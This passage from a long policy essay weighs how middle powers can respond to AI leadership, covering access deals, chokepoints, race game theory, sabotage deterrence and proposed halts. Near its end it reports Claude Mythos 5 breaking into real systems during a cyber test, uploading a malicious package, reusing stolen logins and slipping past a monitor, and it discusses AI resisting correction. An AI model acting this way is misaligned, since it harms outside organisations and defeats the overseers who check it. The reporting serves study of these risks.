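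Compute is already a burden for followers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, according to scaling01. Training and serving models of that size takes many chips, and China is short of chips.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models may have another advantage, because their developers can train directly on feedback from users. A developer that publishes its model's parameters cannot see what most people do with their copies, so it gets less of this feedback. Lambert also thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, because companies need revenue from AI to pay for further investment. Followers that sell cheaply may struggle to keep up even if their researchers are just as good.

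### When a constant lag is a growing gap

A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader and still fall further behind in what its AI can do. Suppose it is always six months behind. If progress is steady and the leader's time horizon doubles every six months, the leader's horizon is always twice the follower's. If progress accelerates, the leader's horizon might double in the first six months, quadruple in the next six and grow eightfold in the six after that. It would then be twice the follower's after six months, four times after a year and eight times after 18 months.

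| Month | Steady: leader | Steady: follower | Accelerating: leader | Accelerating: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| 12 | 40 hours | 20 hours | 80 hours | 20 hours |
| 18 | 80 hours | 40 hours | 640 hours | 80 hours |

With steady doubling, the leader's horizon is always twice the follower's, although the difference in hours keeps growing. But if progress accelerates, the ratio rises from two to four to eight, even though the lag is still six months. By month 18, the leader's AI has an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person 16 working weeks, compared with two weeks for the follower's AI.

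In general, if the lag is *L* months and the leader's horizon doubles every *T* months, the leader's horizon is 2^(*L*/*T*) times the follower's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applied this in September to open-weight and closed models, with a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, and got a ratio of 1.74. With the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3. (METR had changed some of its tasks, so the two doubling times are only roughly comparable.)

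The evidence that progress is accelerating is mixed. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. But Epoch AI found that from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, the best score rose in a straight line at 14 points a year, which looks like a single increase in pace. METR's latest figures suggest another increase since then, and AI's growing role in AI research is a reason to expect more. Followers could speed up as well. By Mozilla's estimate, open-weight models have been doubling their time horizons every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates had continued, open-weight models would have caught up in about 11 months.

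How much the gap matters depends on the task. In Mozilla's comparison, open and closed models could both do tasks of under eight hours, and neither could do tasks of more than twelve, so the closed model had an advantage only in between. For some dangerous uses, followers already have enough capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that in October researchers used GLM-5.3, which was then months behind the frontier, to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Another country's better model would not take that ability away, but it could help that country find and repair flaws in its own software first, and a few months' lead could be very useful for that.

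## The case for secure access and bargaining power instead of a national model

Many people who expect the best AI to matter a great deal still advise most countries not to build it. They take premises 2 and 3 seriously but reject premise 6. They think a middle power should buy frontier AI from the companies that make it, use it well, and hold something that would make cutting off access damaging to the seller.

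Leicht explains in *Import Imperatives* why merely good AI may not be enough. In some markets tiny advantages decide who wins, which is why high-frequency traders spend heavily to save microseconds. Attackers will have models close to the best, so defenders will need them too, and governments will have to deal with large numbers of regulatory filings and lawsuits written with AI. A country needs access to a frontier model for these purposes but does not need to own one.

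Leicht also worries about how paying for a national model would affect a government's decisions. Ministers who have put a few hundred million into a domestic developer will be tempted to believe its progress reports and wait another year. They may also push public offices and companies to use the domestic product. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht expects such protection to spread, because companies with worse AI would struggle to compete abroad and would need protection too. The country might still grow, but it would have little to trade, because it would have only a second-best version of something the leader already has. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later reopened successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. For an ageing European economy, the gap would probably have widened by the time it reopened.

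This is a good argument against propping up a weak national champion, but it does not apply to a coalition that reached the frontier. Leicht objects to such a coalition mainly because of its price.

### Access over ownership

The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, published the fullest version of this advice in January 2026, in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices within a system that no country controls alone. It points out that only 32 countries host data centres built for AI, so most governments cannot be completely independent.

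They describe a three-way trade-off between control over critical systems, the capability that comes from using the world's best systems, and coherence among a country's regulation, budget, industry and diplomacy. No state can maximize all three. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, gained capability but lost some control when it accepted export controls and limits on its work with China in exchange for access to advanced American compute.

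Song and colleagues want each government to decide which uses of AI must run at home, such as national security and health care, and to buy the rest. They say it should pool demand from across the country to gain bargaining power with suppliers, and insist on systems that let it swap one model for another. They also warn against "sovereignty as a service", their term for foreign companies' local clouds that look independent but deepen the customer's dependence.

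Within months, access proved harder to get. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a short list of American organisations. Singapore's senior minister of state Tan Kiat How told parliament on 5 May that his government had no direct access and could not assume early access to future models, according to ORF Middle East. Anthropic later extended Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, but less than two weeks later the June export order ended that access.

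### Four possible futures

How much a country should pay to secure access depends on how AI develops. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy sort the possibilities by how fast the best models improve and by the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives.

If AI progress is fast and the gap between the leader and its followers is large, the result is Chokepoint World, in which followers can no longer copy the leader and Washington restricts access to the best models. Allies might then lobby for a privileged tier of access. The paper advises some middle powers to find a position in the supply chain, or another form of mutual dependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

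The other three scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Tiered Access fits slow progress with a large gap, where a country's place in the queue for the best models matters most, so it should negotiate for a good one. Transform or Die fits fast progress with a small gap, where everyone can get powerful AI and the danger is reorganising government and industry too slowly. Adopt for Advantage fits slow progress with a small gap, where countries have cheap models and time to learn, so they can gain an advantage by using AI better than their competitors.

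Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider supply-chain chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. A company that makes an essential part for AI hardware earns money whenever demand for that hardware is high. If the leading state also restricts access to its models, the company's home country can use the supply of that part to bargain. A national model is useful in fewer futures. It duplicates something the country could get cheaply if the gap between the leader's models and the rest is small, and when the gap is large, it helps only if it comes close to the frontier.

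The authors acknowledge that the two variables are linked, because progress that depends on huge amounts of compute could be fast and also favour the leader. The world may also move from one scenario to another. They therefore advise governments to keep their options open without waiting for certainty. Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, when nobody could be sure the investment would succeed.

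### Making access hard to withdraw

Leicht distinguishes three things that an AI supplier might do to a foreign customer, and each calls for a different defence.

A supplier might raise its prices or offer a weaker model. A state can protect itself by using several suppliers and building software that works with any of their models. This is the usual remedy for dependence on a software company, and it is fairly cheap.

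The supplier might also ration access. Microsoft can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, but every answer from an AI model uses scarce chips. A developer that runs short of chips may serve its home market first or keep them for training. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that efficiency gains do not solve this, because they make last year's capabilities cheap while the newest models keep getting more expensive to run. A country cannot stockpile AI as it does oil, but it can buy from data centres in several places, such as Norway, the Gulf and its own territory, so that a shortage in one does not cut off its whole supply.

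The worst case is a complete cut-off. Having several suppliers helps little if they are all subject to the same government, as customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI discovered in June. Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work and a weaker model in reserve. He suggests that European allies could share a reserve model and keep a company such as Mistral in business for that purpose. At the doubling time that METR reports, a model six months behind the frontier would have a time horizon a little under a third of the leader's. It would be at a serious disadvantage against a better-equipped attacker, but it would keep hospitals and tax offices running. An open-weight model could do the same job at much lower cost. The case for paying for a reserve therefore depends on the risk that Chinese developers stop publishing their models, or on distrust of the ones they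 have published.

Leicht's most concrete proposal is for countries to host American companies' data centres in return for access to frontier models. The host country provides cheap electricity, and the company signs a contract guaranteeing access. If the company breaks the contract, the host stops supplying power, and the company is left with an expensive data centre it can't run. If the American government orders companies to cut off access, those that stand to lose their investment will lobby against the order.

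Such a deal can deter a breach only if the penalty outweighs the gain from it. The threat of losing a few billion dollars might deter a company from favouring its domestic customers, but a government that believed a model could decide a war would accept the loss. Large data centres also take time to build, so a country that starts now would have little leverage for the first few years.

The economist Cristina Caffarra makes a more basic objection in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), which describes this approach as begging for access in exchange for permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks. She also attacks a newer proposal by Leicht, under which Europe would combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models, because she expects it to deepen American companies' hold on European industry. Her objection is serious for anyone relying on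 bargaining power, since industrial data is among Europe's better assets and a country cannot easily take it back once an American developer has trained on it.

### Winning through adoption

Fast adoption is the part of the strategy that needs the least cooperation from Washington. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete with the superpowers, and even lead, in fitting frontier AI into their governments and economies. They leave four questions open, according to the summary from the Foundation for American Innovation:

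- Which contracts and institutions could guarantee access for the long term?
- How can governments reorganise themselves to make good use of AI?
- Which bottleneck in the AI economy could a given country occupy?
- How can a country support its citizens if income moves from wages to capital, and from its own economy to the countries that build AI?

The last question is the hardest for a country that owns no developer, because it cannot easily tax the profits. A proposal in Forethought's newsletter gives some reasons for optimism. AI creates value only when combined with factories, expert knowledge, trusted brands and physical labour, most of which are outside the United States. Companies that produce general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small share of the gains, and competition between AI developers should hold prices down. If these points are right, much of the income from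 AI would go to people in other countries.

Adopting imported AI can both strengthen and weaken a country's bargaining power. According to the proposal, losing a large foreign customer is costly for an AI company. But a country that runs its hospitals and factories on imported AI could lose essential services in a cut-off, and would suffer much more than one that had barely started using it. Fast adoption strengthens a country's position only if it can switch suppliers or fall back on a reserve.

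### Chatham House's four strategies

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four broader national strategies.

| Strategy | What the country does | Examples | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Dominates one part of the AI supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan | Choosing a part that later loses its importance |
| Align | Commits to the United States or China in return for access | United Arab Emirates | The superpower changes its priorities |
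| Share | Pools money and bargaining with other countries | European Union | Members fail to hold together |
| Hedge | Combines foreign suppliers and builds a few critical systems itself | Japan, Singapore | High complexity, and suspicion from every supplier |

Chatham House regards the UAE as a valued partner of the United States rather than a vassal, because it brought capital, energy and a useful location to the negotiations. A poorer country that aligned with a superpower would get worse terms. The institute recommends that countries that align have written agreements specifying when the superpower may suspend access, and enough domestic expertise to leave if the terms get worse.

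A country that specialises also has to keep what it has built. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss, although many people in Britain took the price as a compliment at the time. The think tank wants governments to have the power to block such purchases.

### Chokepoints and retaliation

The Netherlands and Taiwan have the best-known chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan produces nearly all the advanced chips used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips for companies such as Nvidia.

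An interruption at TSMC would hurt sooner than one at ASML, because new chips would stop arriving almost at once. If ASML stopped deliveries, chipmakers could keep using their existing machines for as long as they could maintain them, and the shortage would appear when they tried to expand. Either could be very damaging in an industry that is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that new AI chip capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year. If a leader's compute would normally grow at that rate, a year without any new chips would leave it with 40 percent of the compute it had expected to have.

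That leverage has been much weaker in practice than on paper. The Substack writer guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls ASML the most rigorous test of a European chokepoint and concludes that it gave the Dutch almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls. Instead, it attracted more American pressure. The United States could respond in other areas where the Netherlands was much weaker, including security, trade and the financial system. American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Taiwan is in an even more awkward position, because it relies on American support against China and could hardly withhold chips from the United States.

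Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that the United States would react even to a cautious effort by middle powers to build some independent capacity. It could attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining, or restrict semiconductor imports on national security grounds under Section 232. Even Japan, a strong supplier, would be exposed. Its Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

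For this reason Brookings advises middle powers to make the mutual dependence more visible and better organised instead of using their chokepoints to apply pressure. Both sides would then have a reason for restraint. No ally would have to make a threat, because officials in Washington can work out what would happen if Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory chips stopped arriving. But this works only if those officials believe the allies might stop supplying them, and the ASML case gives them little reason to believe it.

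As a remedy, guywj proposes pooling the chokepoints. His list, borrowed from a piece Judith Dada wrote in the *Economist* after the June order, includes ASML, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. The United States would find it harder to punish all of these countries than to punish one. It could still tempt members away with separate deals, but a coalition that builds its own frontier model faces the same danger, and pooling existing assets costs far less. If the coalition held together but failed to secure access, its members could then build a model together. Nobody has tried pooling chokepoints this way, so the ASML case does not show that it would fail.

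### A holder that can rebuild the supply chain

A chokepoint gives other states bargaining power only while the state that controls the AI depends on it. If that state has enough spare chips and parts to last *S* months and needs *R* months to replace the missing supplier, a cut-off causes a shortage of *R* − *S* months. In a hypothetical case, a state with one year's stock that needs five years to replace the supplier faces a four-year shortage. If superhuman AI shortens the replacement time to 18 months, the shortage lasts six months, and a state that expects a cut-off can avoid the shortage by stockpiling more.

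Even if the AI were excellent at engineering, *R* would not fall to zero, because someone would still have to build the factories, polish the mirrors and correct faults that appear only in production. The holder might also avoid the problem by training models more efficiently or by making good chips with older machines. A chokepoint in software or design would therefore disappear sooner than one that depends on precision manufacturing.

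Leicht doubts that AI will quickly make allied industry unnecessary. He thinks AI multiplies existing industrial capacity, so it is worth more when there is more of that capacity. Suppose AI doubles the output of any factory that uses it. An ally with 50 units of industrial capacity then contributes 100 units of output, so better AI makes the ally more valuable. A United States without allies would need much better AI than China's to make up for its smaller industrial base. But the argument assumes that factories remain slow to build. If AI and robots could build new ones quickly, the country with the AI could add 50 units of its own. It would no longer need the ally's factories, and the ally would lose its bargaining power.

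*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage keeps growing until it is decisive. If so, a chokepoint would matter before or early in an intelligence explosion and hardly at all afterwards. Leicht is less pessimistic, but he also expects the terms on offer to get worse as AI becomes more important, and he advises countries to negotiate as early as they can. In *The Awareness Gap*, he mentions that countries that expected to lose from AI could use a chokepoint to slow the technology down, by restricting ASML's exports. He calls this an appealing "desperation move".

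### Trading on the need for allies against China

The Forethought proposal has a more aggressive plan for this early period. It argues that the United States needs help because it is unclear whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first, or which would win the industrial contest that followed. Middle powers should provide chips, data centres and diplomatic support, and demand in return that their companies get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies and that their armed forces get comparable access. They could also buy large stakes in the leading AI companies in exchange for guarantees.

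The United States has little reason to agree if its allies will support it anyway. The author therefore wants middle powers to build a relationship with China and be willing to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment if Washington refuses. He concedes that this is far outside what politicians would currently consider. The plan would also invite the retaliation that Brookings describes, and democracies that moved to China would still depend on one dominant supplier, which would have weaker models and a more repressive government.

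Washington is already trying to make such a move harder. Its Pax Silica initiative to secure AI supply chains has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter which said that countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The apparent target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover an independent coalition of middle powers. The State Department declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it would send the letter. The draft suggests that American officials value these partners enough to want them exclusively. That supports the premise of the Forethought proposal, but it also makes the proposal's threat riskier to carry out.

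Even a successful bargain might not last. The United States could promise access while it needed allied chips and break the promise once it had superintelligence and no longer needed them. The Forethought paper proposes giving allies a way to disable American data centres if the United States withdraws access, and designing the superintelligence itself to refuse to crush other states. The threat to data centres would still work after chips became easy to replace, but the United States would have to agree to it while it still needed its allies. Even an American government that planned to keep its word might refuse, because a means of shutting down its most important infrastructure would also be a target for China.

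## The case that no state should seek dominance through AI

Some writers accept that superhuman AI would be decisive but conclude that no state should try to get it first, because they think a race would endanger the winner nearly as much as the losers. By contrast, countries that build their own frontier model and countries that bargain for access to someone else's both assume that somebody will build superhuman AI.

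### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, build this case from their opponents' own assumptions. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. In late 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a similar programme for artificial general intelligence. Anyone who wants such a race, they argue, must assume two things:

1. Superhuman AI would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage.
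2. States understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the United States.

The first danger is war. If American AI would put China at America's mercy, Chinese leaders who understood this might attack the data centres before the project was finished. They could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles and gamble that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. There would be no such risk if China did not know what superhuman AI could do, but then China would not be racing to build it. The United States could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be enormous, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for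 safety. Better security against spies would stop China from erasing the American lead by stealing the AI, but that would give China more reason to attack.

The second danger is that the AI escapes its developer's control. An AI that could defeat the world's strongest armies could also defeat its developer. A decisive lead would probably require a sudden jump in ability, because rivals would have time to match or disrupt gradual progress. A sudden jump would also leave the least time to test the AI.

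Finally, whoever commanded the AI would have the same advantage over American courts, legislators and soldiers as over foreign armies, so the United States could lose its own democracy if it achieved dominance this way.

A supporter of racing cannot easily give up the first assumption, because without a decisive advantage there is much less reason to hurry. The second is easier to weaken, since governments may know enough to compete in AI and still be unwilling to start a war over it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make an attack less likely.

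On control, the usual reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make the AI safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that this works only if China does not attack first and Washington then chooses safety over speed. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. On democracy, a supporter of seeking dominance can say that American institutions would survive, or that even a damaged American system would be better than Chinese domination. *The Manhattan Trap* cannot refute the second claim, because it depends on how much worse someone thinks Chinese rule would be.

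### Why promises may not prevent an attack

The United States could try to avoid war by promising not to abuse its advantage. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such promises can fail. A state that expects to become much weaker has a reason to fight now, and its rival cannot bind itself to be generous after gaining the upper hand. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

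Suppose two equally strong states share 100 units of wealth and territory, 50 each. If they fight today, each has an even chance of taking everything, and each loses 10 units whether it wins or not. Fighting would leave each state with 40 units on average, less than the 50 it already has, so both prefer peace.

Now suppose there is a probability *q* that one of them, the leader, will soon have AI that lets it win 95 percent of the time with almost no losses. It could then demand 95 units and leave its rival with 5. If the rival waits, it can expect 5*q* + 50(1 − *q*), or 50 − 45*q*. If it attacks now, it can expect 40. Attacking is better once *q* exceeds 10/45, or about 22 percent.

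Both states would be better off if the leader promised its rival 45 units for ever. The leader would keep 55 units, more than the 40 it could expect from a war. But once it had the AI it could take 95, and nothing would force it to settle for less. The rival may attack even if the leader is sincere, because the leader's next government might break the promise.

The rival does better by attacking when its losses from war would be less than 45*q*. A war between nuclear powers would cause far greater losses. If each side lost 40 units, the rival would attack only if it thought the AI was at least 89 percent likely to arrive, and if each lost more than 45, the rival would never attack. The decision to attack therefore depends heavily on whether leaders believe that a limited strike would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think leaders might believe this, and cite a war game about an AI race in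 which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They are less confident that either would hold back if the rival were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. President Kennedy put the chance that the crisis would escalate to nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025).

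A commitment problem disappears if the stronger state can bind itself. Forethought has proposed giving allies a way to disable American data centres for this purpose. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI might also help states make binding commitments. However, states would need those commitments before the most dangerous period, and AI might not be good enough by then.

### Deterrence by sabotage

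A state would lose less by sabotaging a rival's AI project than by going to war to stop it. In the example above, if sabotage meant losing only 5 units and reliably ended the leader's project, it would be worthwhile whenever the AI was more than 11 percent likely to arrive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect rivals to reason this way.

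Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, each great power would threaten to disable any project that was about to give another country superintelligence. It would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every government believed its rivals would do this, none would gain by making a bid for dominance. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter statement of the idea in TIME, predicts that this arrangement will become the default once governments understand the stakes.

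A trailing state would not need frontier AI to threaten the leader with sabotage. The TIME article gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting superintelligence first but could still threaten American data centres. If that is right, premise 6 is wrong for any country with good enough hackers or missiles, though most middle powers have neither. Hacking also increasingly depends on AI, and Kimi K3's poor results in the British and American cyber tests suggest that a country whose AI fell far behind could lose the ability to sabotage the leader.

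Critics often object that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Both sides would recognise a missile launch, but AI improves continuously. The TIME article says the United States should retaliate against "any rival destabilizing AI project", which is very open to interpretation. One government might see AI's growing role in Anthropic's research as the start of an intelligence explosion, while another might see ordinary use of good software.

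Even with a clear rule, governments might not know when a rival had broken it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A data centre running an intelligence explosion could look much like one serving customers. A government that guessed wrong might attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

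The third criticism is about escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) prefers deterrence to a race, but warns that deterrence could become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very hard to hack, because the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. Developers already have strong reasons to improve their security to prevent theft of their models, and those improvements leave rivals with fewer mild options.

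The proposal partly answers all three criticisms. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to announce in advance that it will retaliate against bids for superintelligence, to improve its surveillance of foreign AI programmes, and to develop stronger cyberattack capabilities so that it doesn't have to use missiles. Better surveillance would help most, but each side would also learn exactly where to strike.

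### Whether the holder would control its AI

Premises 4 and 5 assume that the AI obeys the state that built it. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the results they want, and they cannot fully see what goals this produces. More resources and less interference would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so a superhuman AI with the wrong goals might resist correction and take control for itself. That would endanger everyone, including people in countries that never joined the race. Rendall and colleagues think the possible harm is too large to ignore even if its probability is low.

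In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

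Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the proof was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

This is weak evidence that AI will seek power. Anthropic found that the models pursued only their assigned tasks and did not try to hide their actions, and it believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. The assessment raises more concern about developers' ability to predict and detect bad behaviour. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal the problem, and one of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's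 written reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake. A government racing a rival would have less time to find such faults.

In May, Anthropic urged the United States to extend its lead over China. It now cites these difficulties as a reason to slow frontier AI development in a coordinated and verifiable way.

### When restraint serves a state's own interest

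Fear of losing control may not be enough to stop a race. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States is about to build superhuman AI and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superhuman AI if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese domination and an uncontrolled AI as equally bad, so it takes the 10 percent risk and builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

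Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is possible because each side would rather hold back if the other did. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. The paper illustrates it with payoffs like these for one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a state could keep to the agreement even if it seriously doubted that its rival would.

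This conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do, and both would end up with 1 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and many supporters of racing see the situation roughly this way.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for restraint to pay. (One of them, Anthony Aguirre, runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.) In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs *C*. If the rival is holding back, a state does better to hold back too when

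*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*B*))/0.15 − 1

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning if both behave the same way, and *W* is how much the winner gains over the loser, with 1 meaning that the loser gets nothing. *B* is the boost that a state gets from racing, which is smaller when the outcome is harder to predict. A second formula gives the value of *C* at which a state should hold back even if its rival races. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

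| Assumptions | *C* needed to hold back if the rival does | *C* needed to hold back whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, fairly predictable race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, less predictable race | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30 percent of the value of winning, fairly predictable race | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds they face a trust dilemma, and above the second they both hold back. In the first row, the gap between defeat and catastrophe must be at least 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. That condition is easily met for someone who thinks human extinction is vastly worse than foreign domination, but not for a leader who thinks the two are equally bad, as in the American example above.

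In the model, the weaker competitor is also harder to persuade. If the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning a fairly predictable race, it should match a rival's restraint once *C* reaches 0.4. The follower should do so only once *C* reaches 2.8, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues also expect restraint to be harder with more competitors. If so, governments that joined the race because of premise 6 would make an agreement less likely.

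The model leaves out the risk of war, and that risk should make racing less attractive. Its "pause" is a delay for safety, after which one state still wins, so the model is more useful for understanding how to slow a race than how to end one permanently.

### Proposals for a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. In September 2026, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act before another warning. That month Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) called on every country to license AI developers, stop AI from improving itself, and bar companies from its market if they failed to meet basic safety requirements.

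Middle powers could try the last of these without waiting for Washington or Beijing, and Europe's market is large enough for the threat to matter. Together with restrictions on ASML's chipmaking machines, this measure would give them some means of slowing a race they could not win. Both measures would invite the retaliation that Brookings predicts.

So far, middle powers' governments have asked for less. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities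 and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither plan would stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

The two leading powers, the United States and China, have begun to discuss AI. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, but within days he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Either country could keep that agreement and still race to build superintelligence.

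On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree among themselves on a cap on how far AI may surpass people, and raise it as their safeguards improve, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

### Checking that others have stopped

Any halt has to deal with cheating. Inspectors need to see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but a government will refuse inspections that could reveal its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this point from research on arms control, which suggests that treaties work best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and is not yet part of everyday life. They think superhuman AI meets both conditions, because building it would require huge data centres that satellites can see, and nobody depends on it yet. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices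 built into chips could provide further evidence.

The first condition looks doubtful in 2026. The companies most likely to build superhuman AI are the ones that sell today's models, and they use similar chips and methods for both. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not what is running inside it. Inspectors would need to examine the work itself, which would expose commercial secrets and perhaps military ones. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, monitoring large data centres could give researchers years more to work on safety, but it could not enforce a permanent ban.

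Rendall and colleagues also recommend that rival states share what they learn about AI safety, which needs no treaty or inspectors. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superhuman AI, so each has a reason to share. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

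## Whether the leader's economy would outgrow and drain the others

Premise 2 combines the claims that a lead in AI turns into income and that much of this income comes from other countries. The first could be true without the second, since a leader might become enormously rich by building new industries at home while its neighbours also grew, only more slowly. Economic models from Forethought and RAND address the first claim. Whether the second is true depends mainly on how much AI companies can charge.

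### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them doesn't change, so if the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's today, it would still be eight times the size in a century.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought paper, thinks advanced AI could end this pattern. A rich country today can build more factories, but it can't manufacture people to work in them. If AI and robots could do all the work that people do, the country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson represents this with a formula:

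*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

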